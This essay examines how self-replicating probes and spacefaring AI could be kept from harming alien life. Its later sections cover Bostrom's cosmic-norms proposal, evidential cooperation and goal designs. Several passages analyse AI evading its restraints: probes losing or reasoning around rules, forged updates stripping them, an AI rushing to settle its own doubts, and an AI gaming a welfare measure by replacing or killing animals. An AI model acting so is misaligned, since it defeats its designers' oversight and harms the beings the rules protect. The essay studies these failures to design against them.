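The physicist Frank Tipler (1981), in *Extraterrestrial intelligent beings do not exist*, used self-replicating probes to argue that humans are alone in the galaxy. A civilization would have to pay only for the first few probes, since those would build the rest. The probes could explore the galaxy in under 300 million years, according to Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe*. As Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) explains, only one civilization would have had to send them for them to reach us. Nobody has found a probe here, so Tipler concluded that no such civilization exists.

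The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman argued in 1983 that a prudent civilization would never build self-replicating probes. According to Centauri Dreams, they thought the probes would behave too much like a virus and endanger their makers along with everyone else. Ellery reports their estimate that unchecked probes would consume the galaxy within 150 generations, reach a population of about $10^{47}$ and then consume one another.

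A population of about $10^{47}$ probes is possible only if the probes are tiny. The Milky Way's stars weigh about $10^{41}$ kilograms, which leaves a milligram per probe. But heavier machines barely change the conclusion, because 450-tonne factories would use up the same mass in fewer than 120 doublings.

Ellery argues that extinctions in nature show self-replication can stop. This is weak reassurance, since other species replaced the extinct ones and life has kept replicating for about four billion years. His better argument is that designers can limit the number of generations and correct copying errors.

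Readers raised practical objections to Tipler's article in *Extraterrestrial intelligence* (Physics Today, 1982). The astronomer Frank Drake complained that Tipler treated whatever is possible as inevitable. Drake estimated that one fast probe would take at least $10^{22}$ joules, as much energy as the United States then produced in a century. That would deter a government, but a Dyson swarm around the Sun would collect that much in less than 30 microseconds. Jonathan Katz thought people might never learn to build self-replicating machines, and wrote that no existing machine was closer to reproducing itself than an abacus.

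Prudence can explain why nobody has seen alien probes only if every civilization exercises it, and Ellery doubts that all of them would give up something so useful. Sagan and Newman could still be right that building an unrestrained probe is reckless even if they are wrong about aliens, because the case for prudence among designers on Earth doesn't depend on what anyone else does.

### Rules that depend on finding life

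A rule could require a probe to survey each system before copying itself there. Ellery's minimum equipment is a set of telescopes covering everything from X-rays to radio, though he describes the automatic interpretation of their data as an under-developed field. The survey takes instruments and time, and it protects alien life only if another rule specifies how the probe must respond to the results.

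One such rule forbids probes from copying themselves in any system with signs of life. This spares the living planet and the system's asteroids, which a native civilization might need one day. The rule fails when a survey misses life. If one system in a thousand has life and surveys detect 90% of it, then about one in 10,000 of the systems that appear lifeless will be inhabited.

A stricter rule allows a probe to copy itself only in systems where it has good evidence that there is no life, not merely where it has found no signs of life. If an icy moon has a sealed ocean, for example, the probe could not show that the moon is lifeless without drilling, so the rule would forbid copying anywhere in that system.

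Either rule should slow the expansion less than the share of skipped systems suggests. The typical distance between usable stars is inversely proportional to the cube root of their density. A probe that avoided a fifth of all systems would travel about 8% farther on each trip, and one that avoided four-fifths would travel about 71% farther.

Ellery considers it ethical to take a system's resources if no civilization is using them, if the place is biologically barren (which he equates with a lack of tectonic activity), or if the inhabitants agree to a trade. Read literally, these conditions are each sufficient, so a probe could mine the ocean world simply because its animals have no industry. Designers would do better to require that a place be both unused and barren unless its inhabitants agree to a trade.

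None of these rules protects life that arises later, as it did on Earth. Protecting young worlds requires a rule about habitable conditions, which would put many more systems off limits. Ellery suggests that a visiting probe might instead bury a gift on a moon to compensate a future civilization, such as a machine that can build any other machine. The gift would be useless if the mining had prevented that civilization from evolving, and it could give a young species the technology that Sagan and Newman feared.

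A probe could also halt whenever it is in doubt. This would protect slow or unfamiliar organisms that meet the threshold for suspecting sentience but can't be confirmed as sentient. The difficulty is deciding when to resume, because a probe that waited for certainty might wait forever. Astronomers have argued for years over one gas on K2-18 b. If the probe asked Earth from 1,000 light-years away, the answer would take 2,000 years. That delay is acceptable if the probe can use another system in the meantime, but an AI that decides for itself when its doubts are resolved has an incentive to resolve them quickly.

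### How large a buffer should be

A buffer zone bars probes from copying themselves within a set distance of a living world. It leaves a margin for accidents and gives a future civilization room to grow. The probes would need a shared map of living worlds, and each would check its position against the map before building.

The share of the galaxy's stars that would be off limits to probes depends on which worlds get a buffer. Near the Sun there are about 0.004 stars per cubic light-year, so a buffer with a radius of 50 light-years contains about 2,100 stars. In the earlier case where life is common, one star in a million has animals, and buffers around all of those would cover only about 0.2% of the galaxy's stars. If one star in a thousand had microbes, and every world with microbes had a buffer, about 88% of all stars would lie inside at least one.

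The same buffer could be far too small for a civilization. One whose energy use grew by 1% a year would go from using all the light of one star to using all the light of 2,100 stars in less than 800 years. It would then reach a border that others had set before it existed. Under the grabby aliens model, it might otherwise have expanded across whole galaxies. The buffer could be widened when a civilization appeared, but only if the probes outside it moved away.

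Stars move relative to one another, so a factory built outside the buffer around a living world could later drift into it. At 30 kilometres per second, it would cover a light-year every 10,000 years and could go from the edge of a 50-light-year buffer to the living world at its centre in half a million years. The rule would have to require factories to shut down or leave, as well as forbid new ones. News of a living world also travels no faster than light, so a probe might build nearby before the news reached it.

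### Limits on numbers, and a ban

In *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, Ellery (2022) designs a limit on the number of generations, modelled on telomeres, the ends of chromosomes that shorten as cells divide. Each probe has a tail of blank memory cells. Before copying itself, the probe physically removes one memory cell, and its copy gets an equally short tail. A probe with no tail left can't reproduce. Ellery prefers physical removal because it is harder to undo than a change to a number in software.

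The counter works well for one copy per generation. To make two copies with equal tails, the probe needs a second counter, and if that one jams, the probe may go on copying without limit. Ellery compares this failure to cancer. As a backup, he would store a computer virus that activates when a machine starts a third copy. The virus would reset the machine's neural networks so that they could only reproduce their own settings, leaving the machine useless. He considered cutting the networks' connections instead, but tiny metal whiskers might grow across the gaps.

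A cap on the number of generations protects living worlds only by keeping most places out of the probes' reach. If the population triples each generation, thirteen generations would produce about 1.6 million probes, fewer than one for every 150,000 stars in the Milky Way. Twenty-four generations would cover the galaxy, so a cap that high would protect only other galaxies. The cap does not affect how probes treat the worlds they reach. It can also end an expansion too early. If half of all new probes failed on the way, the population would only double each generation, and thirteen generations would yield 8,192 probes.

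A complete ban would protect every world from copies, including worlds whose life the probes would have failed to detect. Ellery thinks a ban is unrealistic because the machines are too useful. He lists several reasons to send them, including scouting, insurance against disaster and the advantage of arriving first, and says the only reason not to is indifference to knowledge. He leaves out the danger to others, on which Sagan and Newman based their argument.

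An AI could also explore without self-replicating probes. With a Dyson swarm, it could send a 10-kilogram probe at 1% of light speed to each of the galaxy's 250 billion stars, using about 0.03 seconds of the swarm's output, not counting braking and losses. Together the probes would weigh as much as an asteroid a little over a kilometre wide. Ćirković expects even civilizations that stay near home to monitor the galaxy with probes of some kind. Under a ban on copying, an AI would therefore give up the use of other stars' resources but could still learn what is there. Like any ban, it would fail if one capable builder ignored it.

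### When copies lose the rule

Suppose each copy has a chance $e$ of losing the rule while everything else still works. Among $N$ copies, the expected number of failures is

$$N \times e.$$

If each of $N$ copies independently has a probability $e$ of losing the rule, the chance that none loses it is $(1-e)^N \approx \exp(-Ne)$. With 100 billion copies and $e$ at one in a billion, about 100 probes lose the rule, and the chance that none does is effectively zero. For a 99% chance of no failure, $e$ would have to be about one in ten trillion.

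A faulty probe's descendants also lack the rule. In the expansion to 282 billion probes, about 280 new failures would occur. Even if faulty probes multiplied no faster than the others, there would be about 4,500 of them by the 24th generation, because some failures would happen early and have many descendants.

Probes that lost their restraint rules would probably multiply faster than the others, since they would skip surveys, use every system and ignore buffer zones. Suppose probe populations triple each generation, and a generation takes 110 years with restraint and 100 without. After 10,000 years, the unrestrained population would be about 20,000 times as large relative to the restrained one as it was at the start, as long as there were still free stars nearby. Once the restrained probes have taken the free stars, the only unused systems left are the protected ones. If 250 million systems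 in the galaxy have at least microbes, the descendants of one faulty probe could occupy them all in 18 generations, though travel between stars would make this take a very long time.

Ellery objects that a random error is much more likely to break a probe than to improve it, and that 24 generations are too few for much evolution. This is a good argument against the idea that probes would evolve into skilled hunters, but it is weaker here because a probe can lose a rule without gaining a new ability. One damaged instruction could make a probe skip the survey and leave its factory in working order. Designers could reduce this risk by making the rule essential to the machine, for example by encrypting the building plans with a key computed from the text of the rule. A probe with a corrupted rule then couldn't decrypt its plans.

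Designers also cannot count on faulty lineages to die out. *Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes and Runaway Growth Reconsidered* (Ashworth, 2022) re-examined claims that probes must fail after some number of generations. According to Ellery, expansion continues as long as probes replicate faster than they fail.

### What error correction can fix

Error correction works very well against random damage. If a probe stores the rule in three places and follows the majority, the rule fails only when at least two versions are corrupted. If each version independently has a small chance $e$ of being corrupted, the chance of failure is about $3e^2$. When $e$ is one in a billion, the expected number of failures across 100 billion copies of the probe is 0.0000003, compared with 100 if each probe stored the rule only once. Ellery also suggests the Golay code, which adds 11 check bits to every 12 bits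 of data and can repair up to three errors in each block. In *To evolve or not to evolve* (2019), Ellery and Eiben asked whether designers should deny self-replicating machines the ability to evolve, and Ellery's later designs do deny it.

Copying a rule of restraint perfectly isn't enough to protect alien life. Each probe might copy the rule intact but build its successor a slightly worse telescope, so that after twenty generations the probes could no longer detect life. Ellery would prevent this with precise measurement and calibration during manufacture. If the original rule had a flaw, error correction would preserve that too.

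Ellery wants the probe's control system in read-only memory so that the probe cannot learn to bypass its limits. But he also says that a probe needs to adapt to unfamiliar star systems, which implies learning, and that its makers could improve it by broadcasting new designs. A probe that cannot learn may not recognise life unlike anything in its instructions. One that learns might reason its way around the rule of restraint, and anyone who can forge a message could remove the rule from a probe that accepts updates. Designers could keep only the rule in read-only memory and let the rest of the probe learn, but the part that learns would still decide what counts as life.

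### Policing over light-years

Probes could check one another. Before a launch, a second probe could compare its own rules with the new machine's and test that machine's instruments. Police probes could also guard protected systems and disable any machine that started to mine there.

The guards would have to act without orders from Earth. If a probe turned rogue five light-years from a protected world, a warning sent from nearby would arrive 45 years before a rogue travelling at a tenth of light speed, but only about 18 days before one at 99%. *Would contact with extraterrestrials benefit or harm humanity?* notes that slow messages might make interstellar war too hard to coordinate, and might do the same to peaceful cooperation. A guard already in place avoids most of this difficulty.

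Guards can also malfunction. In another of the 1982 letters, the Nadj family predicted that probes would eventually lose the ability to recognise their own kind and cannibalise one another for parts. A guard with this fault would attack obedient probes. Ellery describes models in which predator and prey probes rise and fall in cycles without either dying out, which suggests that policing might never eliminate the rogues. But predators in those models depend on their prey, whereas guards could build copies of themselves from asteroids and keep hunting when rogues were scarce.

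In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, JordanStone (2025) doubts that any ordinary government could prevent the release of destructive self-replicating machines in a settled galaxy. It would take only one defecting colony, and the essay argues that one would almost certainly release them sooner or later. It suggests a network of coordinated superintelligences that watches the whole galaxy as a possible remedy. However, a release is nearly certain only if the yearly risk stays above some fixed level. If safeguards kept reducing that risk, for instance by half every century, the total risk could stay small forever. The network would also hold enormous power over everyone it protected, so an error in its own goals could be worse than the release it was meant to prevent.

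### Restraint when rivals are expanding

Like the caring settlers discussed earlier, an AI that only had to avoid living worlds would lose little ground to rivals. A cap or a ban would lose it more, because it would stop while its rivals went on, and they might then take the worlds it had spared. If a rival were careless, an AI that wanted to protect life might do better to arrive first, use only dead rock and leave guards, although each guard it copied would be another chance for an error.

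Fear of other civilizations could lead a civilization to abandon even the rules that require little sacrifice. Ellery argues that if two civilizations meet once and know nothing about each other, the prisoner's dilemma favours destroying the other side. Neighbours with a long border would deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain. They could agree to leave the same living worlds alone and check that both sides had done so. Such an agreement would be least stable at the frontier, where each side could gain stars before the other found out.

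### Whether present law offers a basis

Haqq-Misra (2023), in *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty*, argues that the Outer Space Treaty applies beyond the solar system because its wording covers all of outer space. No state may therefore claim another star system as territory. The treaty doesn't necessarily forbid mining, however, so a probe could use an asteroid belt without anyone owning the belt.

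Several of the treaty's duties would help restrain probes but would be hard to carry out. States must continually supervise their companies' missions, and it is already unclear how they would do this on Mars. They must open their installations to visits from other states, which is hardly practical at another star. They must also share the results of their missions as far as is feasible, which could support a common map of worlds with life.

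Under the Outer Space Treaty, a state's control over its craft probably doesn't extend to their copies. A lawyer could argue otherwise, because the treaty preserves ownership of launched objects even when they are "constructed on a celestial body", but the drafters were probably thinking of bases that astronauts assemble. Armed guards may also be illegal, because the treaty forbids military installations on celestial bodies. Haqq-Misra finds little precedent on whether defensive weapons could count as equipment necessary for peaceful exploration.

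A new treaty may not be an effective way to restrain self-replicating probes. The Moon Agreement of 1979 has only 17 parties, none of which can launch spacecraft, and Haqq-Misra expects other new space treaties to face difficulties too. He proposes judging any plan for interstellar government by whether it is technically possible, politically feasible and sustainable over the long term. A rule that depended on inspectors from Earth would not be technically possible.

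Licensing might work, because states must already authorise their companies' missions before launch, while the machine is still within reach. A government could refuse to license any craft that can copy itself, or require its builders to show in a sealed facility that its rules survive many generations of copying. Such a test could reveal an error rate of one in a thousand, but confirming a rate below one in a billion would require building billions of probes. Regulators would therefore have to rely on analysis of the design for these very low error rates, which matter most.

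## Bostrom's proposal that AI should follow cosmic norms

In the draft outline *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) argues that people should build AI that follows cosmic norms, which powerful civilizations elsewhere may share. If such norms exist, they could apply anywhere, whereas treaties and licences restrain an AI only while a government on Earth can enforce them. His case is entirely philosophical, since nobody has observed such a norm or anyone who might hold one.

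### The argument step by step

Bostrom starts from the claim that the cosmic host, the one or more beings whose preferences dominate at the largest scale, probably exists. He gives several independent ways this could be true. The universe may be infinite, or so large that advanced civilizations almost certainly exist somewhere. There may be many universes. We may live in a simulation, in which case somebody runs it. There may be a god, or humans may build a superintelligence that becomes part of the host. His claim does not rely on aliens in the observable universe, which he thinks are arguably unlikely to exist. If there are none, an AI from Earth might never meet a member of the host.

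These beings may also care about places they cannot reach, and may influence them indirectly. Suppose people on Earth care about happy lives everywhere, including in galaxies no craft from Earth could reach. A distant civilization could choose to create more such lives if it predicted that beings like us would respect its norms. We would then have a reason to respect those norms, even though neither side had ever received a signal from the other.

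The host's members might also share norms. Bostrom admits that they could instead ignore or fight one another. But even enemies can favour a common rule, as when two countries at war both wish someone would force them to stop.

If cosmic norms exist, Bostrom thinks we have both prudential and moral reasons to respect them. The prudential reason is that our own interests may depend on how the host responds to our actions. The moral reason could rest on any of three grounds. Morality might partly consist of such norms, or of an idealised version of them. Or we might owe the host some deference, just as a traveller in a shared sleeping compartment has a moral reason to leave the window open if the other passengers have all asked for that, even if strong enough to close it anyway. Finally, the host's views might be evidence of moral truth, since beings who know far more than humans about nearly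 everything else may also know more about right and wrong.

Bostrom concludes that any superintelligence we build should be a "good cosmic citizen". It would respect the host's norms, cooperate widely and avoid pushing its own preferences too hard. It might keep some resources for its own purposes, but the norms would determine how much.

### What the host might want from humans

One of his less welcome conclusions is that the host may want humans to build superintelligence. Humans know little about cosmic norms and have almost no power beyond Earth, while a superintelligence could work out the norms and apply them across galaxies. An AI aligned with the host would pose little risk to it, because the AI would shut itself down if it concluded that the host wanted it gone.

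Bostrom therefore expects the host to dislike delays that make it much more likely that nobody ever builds superintelligence. He argues that the host would have more reason to object to a six-month ban on all advanced AI by world leaders than to a six-month voluntary pause by the leading developer to check its safety measures. Competitors will eventually catch up with the developer, which limits how long the voluntary pause can last. Support for the ban and the power to enforce it could both grow, and the ban might become permanent.

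Building a superintelligence might not be in the interest of the animals on the ocean world. They are safe from Earth as long as nobody here builds an AI that can reach them. A superintelligence would improve their prospects only if it followed norms that protected them, or if it protected them from some other danger.

Bostrom also suggests that the host may care less about an AI's particular goals than about whether the AI is cooperative, which could depend partly on how easily its goals can be satisfied. He thinks human goals are fairly satiable, since we would much rather be certain of getting one galaxy than have a 1% chance of getting a hundred. Under the earlier formula for resource-satiable goals, an AI that needs a hundredth of a galaxy to satisfy half of its goal also prefers the certain galaxy, valuing it about 99 times as much as the gamble. An AI that needs a million galaxies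 to satisfy half of its goal is almost indifferent between the two options.

If misaligned AIs usually want as much as they can get, the host has a reason to prefer that humans solve alignment. But giving an AI a satiable goal could be technically easier than aligning it fully with human wishes, so the host might be content with an AI that humans would regard as a failure. Such an AI would spare most inhabited worlds because it had no use for them, though it could still kill everyone on Earth. Bostrom also mentions a possibility that is worse for humans. The host might prefer that they fail at alignment if failure tends to produce the same goal everywhere and the host consists mostly of AIs with that goal.

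### How norms could form without contact

Civilizations that can never exchange messages cannot negotiate, but Bostrom suggests that they might still arrive at similar values, because similar pressures shaped them or because their AI advisers led them to similar conclusions. They might also adjust their behavior based on what they predict other civilizations will do.

The most developed version of this idea is *evidential cooperation in large worlds* (ECL), which Caspar Oesterheld introduced in 2017. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* (Chi and Aldred, 2024) explains it with the example of two exact copies of one person who will never meet. Each can either take $1 or give the other $2. Whatever the other copy does, taking the dollar leaves a copy $1 better off than giving. But the copies reason identically, so they will either both take $1 or both give and receive $2. Choosing to give is therefore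 good evidence that the other copy will give too.

Under evidential decision theory, that evidence is a reason to give. Only what an act causes matters under *causal decision theory*, so the right choice is to take the dollar. Anyone who is sure of causal decision theory can reject ECL at this step.

Distant aliens' choices might correlate slightly with ours even though they are not our copies, and there could be a great many of them. Chi and Aldred's example has a million agents, of whom 10,000, including you, share your values. You are indifferent to what the others value. Each agent can either create $1 worth of what it values or create $3 worth of benefits divided equally among all million agents. Your choice makes each agent with your values 0.2 percentage points more likely to choose the same way, and each of the others 0.1 points more likely. The table shows the expected gain to your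 values.

| Where the gain comes from | You help only your own values | You share |
|---|---|---|
| Your own act | $1.00 | $0.03 |
| Other agents with your values | $20.00 | $0.60 |
| Agents with different values | $0 | $29.70 |
| Total | about $21 | about $30 |

Sharing is better here even though only three cents of your own $3 go to your values. But if the correlation with agents who have different values were below about 0.07 points instead of 0.1, helping only your own values would be better.

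The aliens we help do not have to be able to help us. In another of Chi and Aldred's examples, agent A can keep $1 or give B $4, B can keep $1 or give C $5, and C can keep $2 or give A $7. If all three reason alike and keep their money, they get $1, $1 and $2. If all three give, A gets $7, B gets $4 and C gets $5. Similarly, an AI from Earth might treat a civilization well and take that as evidence that similar AIs elsewhere will benefit what its makers value, even if the civilization can do nothing in return.

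### How much this raises the stakes for aliens

In *Implications of ECL*, Finnveden concludes that people who accept ECL should plausibly care more about how AI from Earth affects alien civilizations, including those the AI would meet and those whose existence it could only infer. He estimates how much more in a companion essay, *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*. The interventions he considers aim to make even a misaligned AI treat others better, for example by keeping it from becoming spiteful or making rash commitments early on.

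His model compares a benefit to our own values with an equal benefit to the values of a random distant civilization. Without ECL, we care about the second benefit only as far as that civilization's values overlap with ours. Call the average overlap $f$, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means complete overlap. With ECL, our choice is also evidence about what other civilizations will choose. If they each help themselves, we gain only from those that share our values. If they each help a random civilization, we gain equally from all of them, whatever their values. The importance of helping others is therefore multiplied by

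$$1 + \frac{b}{a}\cdot\frac{1-f}{f}$$

where $a$ is the average correlation between our choices and those of civilizations that share our values, and $b$ is the average correlation with those that do not.

Finnveden thought there was a one-third chance that his considered values would be simple, such as a concern for pleasure, and that a third of the relevant civilizations would then share them. If his values were not simple, he guessed he would value benefits to others a tenth as much as benefits to his own values. These guesses put $f$ at about 18%. He felt "pretty clueless" about $b/a$ and guessed a third. The multiplier is then about 2.5, which raises the weight on a random civilization's benefit from 18% to about 45% of the weight on our own.

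He called these numbers terrible and suspected that more thought would lead him to a multiplier between 1.5 and 10. The table applies his formula to other guesses.

| Correlation with unlike civilizations, relative to like ones | 5% overlap in values | 18% overlap | 50% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 20 | 5.6 | 2 |
| One-third as strong | 7.3 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| One-hundredth as strong | 1.2 | 1.05 | 1.01 |

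If ECL is sound, the model gives good support for the claim that ECL makes helping aliens more important, but very little for any particular figure. Finnveden also leaves open how important such help was before applying the multiplier. A tenfold increase would not change the view of someone who thought that nothing we do today could make a misaligned AI kinder to aliens. Finnveden doubts that also cooperating with distant misaligned AIs would more than double the result.

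### Doubts about the host and its norms

The fullest critique of Bostrom's argument is *What can we say about the cosmic host*, which a writer using the name ukc10014 published in March 2026. It sets out a ladder of assumptions, each of which depends on the ones before:

- Something like human rationality is a useful guide to how superintelligences and aliens think.
- At least some of these civilizations can coordinate on a vast scale.
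- They have stable preferences about the cosmos as a whole.
- Some of those preferences give us moral or prudential reasons to act.
- A superintelligence could discover what they are.

If each assumption has an 80% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all five are true is about a third. At 50% each, it is about 3%. The critique questions the first assumption because intelligence on Earth takes many forms. Octopuses, for example, have skilful limbs and solve problems but have never developed technology like ours. Intelligent life may therefore rarely produce a member of the host, but a species that did spread across galaxies would presumably be good at planning. The third assumption is more doubtful, since a very capable civilization might care only about its home or sleep for a trillion years. On waking, it might also reject whatever the others had agreed.

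Bostrom can reply that some of his conclusions don't need every step of the argument. If alien civilizations were wiser than us about morality, their views would be worth considering even if they had never coordinated on anything. A small chance that the cosmic host exists could also justify easy precautions, but it would not justify letting beings who may not exist set an AI's goals.

Another difficulty is that nobody knows what the norms require. *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* accepts ECL in theory but argues that people cannot act on it without knowing which other values their counterparts hold, in what proportions, and what would serve them. Chi and Aldred reply that broad guesses are possible. They suggest that agents who cooperate in this way probably prefer more resources to fewer, and so would welcome opportunities to trade. That is reasonable, but it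 doesn't help the ocean animals, and a general preference for resources might even be a reason to mine their planet.

The March critique suggests that reflective, cooperative civilizations might favour more protective norms: accurate beliefs, some moral weight for every moral patient, priority for preventing extreme suffering, cooperation, and caution about anything irreversible. An AI that followed these norms would probably leave the ocean world alone. However, the list closely resembles the views of some present-day human ethicists, so it is weak evidence of what aliens would agree on.

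Bostrom would leave much of the work of figuring out the norms to a superintelligence, which could understand them better than we can. But thinking alone may not reveal whether the host exists, and the critique points out that an AI might need evidence from astronomy. A superintelligence might also understand the norms without caring about them. Bostrom expects superintelligences to follow norms that serve their own interests, but says they may follow moral ones only if they have moral motives. *ECL-pilled models write constitutions for ASI* reports little sign that present models are naturally drawn to cosmic norms, which almost all of them ranked last in the charter tests described earlier.

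### Power, bad rules and weak correlation

The proposal can also look like a duty to obey the strong. The March critique distinguishes a norm, which lasts because many parties expect one another to keep it, from domination, in which a stronger party imposes a rule while giving up almost nothing. If the host merely dominates, fear might be a good reason to comply, but deference would be hard to defend as a moral duty. Bostrom says we should not insist on the way of sharing influence that seems fairest to us, and one of the arrangements he lists gives more votes to more powerful civilizations.

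His train example works because the passengers have roughly equal claims and have said what they want, but the host, as far as anyone knows, has asked us for nothing. His argument about moral truth avoids the problem of power, since under it we would defer to beings because they know more, not because they could hurt us. But skill at engineering and strategy is weak evidence of moral insight. If competition favours settlers who ignore suffering, as Buhler argues, the most powerful civilizations could be unusually poor moral guides.

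The norms could also be bad. A host of expanding AIs might agree to respect one another's borders and let each member do as it liked within its own. An AI from Earth could then follow every norm and still boil the ocean within its borders. Bostrom allows a good citizen some influence over the norms, but only as much as the norms permit. He also suggests that morality might consist of *idealised* norms, which could exclude the worst ones, but nobody knows what idealising an alien agreement would produce.

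Designers could tell the AI to follow cosmic norms except where these required it to harm sentient beings, in which case human ethics would take precedence. Bostrom criticises people who insist that their own norms must prevail whatever the consequences, but an AI with a few firm exceptions would still defer to cosmic norms on many other matters. The exceptions would also protect the ocean animals if the AI had misjudged what the host wanted.

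ECL is also vulnerable, because it relies on correlation between the choices of unlike minds. DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* that agents' choices plausibly correlate much more with those of agents who share their values than with those of agents who don't. If the correlation with unlike civilizations were only a hundredth as strong, Finnveden's multiplier would be too close to 1 to change anyone's plans.

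Finnveden gives a reason to expect a stronger correlation. The argument for cooperating is nearly the same whatever a person values, so one person's response to it is some evidence of how people with other values will respond. He estimates that, among humans, this evidence is at least 10% as strong as the evidence about people with the same values. But he notes that it might be weaker, because a choice may be evidence mainly about agents very similar to the one who makes it, and shared values may be part of that similarity. He thinks our choices are weaker evidence about misaligned AIs than about evolved aliens, because AIs' minds and the decisions they face differ more from ours.

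Nobody can measure these correlations in beings we have never observed. Chi and Aldred call the question highly contested and take no joint position, although Chi thinks the correlation is strong enough to make cooperation worthwhile.

### Who the norms leave out

Even if the host exists and cooperates well, most alien life will not belong to it. Microbes and animals cannot make agreements, and a civilization without advanced technology has no influence at the largest scale. Most alien life also falls outside ECL. Chi and Aldred recommend, to a first approximation, benefiting agents that also practise this kind of cooperation. In Finnveden's model, a civilization that faces no comparable choice has a correlation of zero and drops out of the formula, and the ocean animals will never face such a choice.

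These beings would be protected only if some members of the host cared about them. Finnveden makes this point about humans, arguing that ECL would persuade a misaligned AI to spare humanity only if some distant agents wanted civilizations like ours preserved more than they wanted other things the AI could do with the same resources. Humanity is therefore in much the same position as any other weak civilization, and an AI that followed cosmic norms might leave humanity very little.

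What the norms happen to say would then make an enormous difference. The table considers four invented examples.

| Possible norm | Microbes | Animals | A weak civilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not take what another member controls | No protection | No protection | None, unless a member claims its star system |
| Treat possible future members well | Probably none | Probably none | Protection if it seems likely to become powerful |
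| Prevent severe suffering | No protection | Some, but the AI might remake their world | Some, but perhaps not for its independence |
| Leave independent life undisturbed | Protection | Protection from visitors, but not from disease or hunger | Protection from visitors, but not from disasters |

Widespread concern about suffering may be the ocean animals' best protection, though it would not help microbes that feel nothing. Finnveden suggests that many aliens might agree with us that suffering is bad but have very different ideas of a good future. If ten times as many agents shared our concern about suffering as shared our hopes for the future, but their choices correlated with ours half as strongly, ECL would increase the value of work against suffering fivefold relative to work toward those hopes.

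Cooperation could also help creatures that many agents care about slightly. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* imagines a million people who each own a distant galaxy and can spend its resources on themselves or on something that everyone values. Suppose each unit spent on protecting life is worth a thousandth as much to every owner as a unit spent selfishly. An owner acting alone would spend selfishly. But if all million owners gave one unit, each would gain the equivalent of a thousand selfish units. Forethought tentatively suggests encouraging ECL for this reason. Cooperation would protect the ocean world only if the owners already valued its protection.

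A further argument for protecting weak civilizations is that every evolved member of the host was once weak, and an AI that does not know how it compares with others might prefer a rule that protects the weaker party. Bostrom similarly notes that self-interest comes closer to morality when agents are uncertain about their own situation. But this uncertainty gives the AI a reason to protect only those whose place it might occupy. That includes weaker civilizations, since the AI could easily turn out to be the weaker of two, but not microbes or fish, since it already knows that it is neither.

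## Ways to build regard for aliens into an AI's goals

An AI that followed cosmic norms could still mine the ocean world, because the animals there can never join an agreement between civilizations. Designers could protect them more reliably by building regard for alien life into the AI's own goals, or at least by trying to keep a misaligned AI from leaving Earth. Nobody has tried these designs on an AI that could reach another star, so the case for each rests mostly on argument.

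Suppose the ocean world's star also has a young, lifeless planet with warm seas where life could arise. The asteroids hold enough metal for the probe's first factory, and the two planets hold far more.

### Naming alien welfare as a goal

The most direct design gives the AI a goal with two parts:

$$U = H + wA$$

Here $H$ measures how well things go for humans, $A$ how well they go for aliens, and $w$ how much the aliens count. If mining the ocean world would add 1 unit to $H$ and subtract 100 from $A$, the AI would spare it when $w$ is above 0.01. The young planet has no inhabitants, so the AI would mine it unless $A$ also covered beings who might evolve there.

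The main danger is that the AI would do whatever raised its designers' measure of $A$. It might replace the ocean's animals with ones that are easier to please. If the present animals suffer more than they enjoy by that measure, it might kill them all. Designers could avoid both results by counting only the losses the AI causes, compared with what would have happened if no probe had come. But the AI would then have no reason to deflect a comet that threatened the animals.

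Developers can already train a modest version of this goal into language models. Animal Ethics' *Why current language models should align* argues that no alignment is neutral. A developer who trains a model to avoid racism and sexism but not to consider animal suffering has in effect decided that animals' interests can be ignored. A model that learned to consider any being that can suffer might also consider aliens, though the tests on animals described earlier give little assurance that it would.

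### Widening CEV to all sentient beings

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would base an AI's goals on what living humans would want after ideal reflection, so aliens would have no direct say. Moret's *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* proposes *sentientist CEV* instead. The AI would aim to fulfil the wishes that all present and future sentient beings it could affect would agree on if they had much longer to think in better conditions.

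Moret compares human-only CEV to an AI company extrapolating only its chief executive's wishes. With enough thought, the executive might come to care about everyone equally, but most people would reject the plan because he might not. Human-only CEV exposes every other sentient being to a similar risk, which Moret thinks is greater because humans already cause animals immense suffering for the sake of taste. Designers can't leave the AI to decide whose wishes count, because it can't start extrapolating until that is settled.

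As with human-only CEV, the AI would work from models of minds, so it would not alter the animals themselves. Moret would include any being with a non-negligible chance of sentience. An ocean animal would almost certainly want not to be boiled, so the probe would have a strong reason to mine elsewhere. Microbes would probably be excluded, and the young planet would have no beings whose wishes the AI could include.

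Moret would have the AI act at each moment on the wishes of beings who already exist, and include new beings once they exist. If the AI instead tried to satisfy everyone who would exist after it acted, it could create eight trillion simple minds that wanted only to see a light stay on. They would outnumber humans a thousand to one, and the AI could satisfy them with almost no effort. Under Moret's rule, the AI would model existing beings as knowing that newcomers will be included, so their modeled wishes could rule out creating minds that would take control.

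Numbers are a problem even without such tricks. Earth has perhaps ten quintillion insects. If each had as much say as a person, humans would have less than a billionth of the total. Moret answers the related worry that predators might contribute violent wishes by pointing out that their victims would be included too, and would want above all to avoid intense suffering. That is a good reason to think nobody would be tortured, humans included, but it doesn't show that humans would keep much influence over their own future. Weighting minds differently would help, but somebody would have to choose the weights.

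Moret also has doubts about sentientist CEV. An AI that got this goal nearly right could do more harm than one with a cruder goal. It might create vast numbers of digital minds because it valued them, then fail to notice that they were suffering. People who wanted human-only CEV might also react so strongly against the wider version that non-humans ended up worse off. Moret concludes that sentientist CEV is the better goal if designers could implement it successfully, but that it is unclear whether they should try.

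### Fixed constraints

With a weighted goal, a large enough gain for humans could justify mining the ocean world. A constraint such as "do not destroy living worlds" would rule that out whatever the gain, and the AI would choose the best remaining plan.

*Position* (2026) proposes a floor of fixed constraints for AI in general, which would require accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules. Even humanity's extrapolated wishes could not override them. For example, an AI that followed CEV might conclude that idealised humans would approve of some well-meant deception, but the floor would forbid it. Similarly, a fixed constraint on living worlds would protect the ocean animals even if idealised humans wanted the metal.

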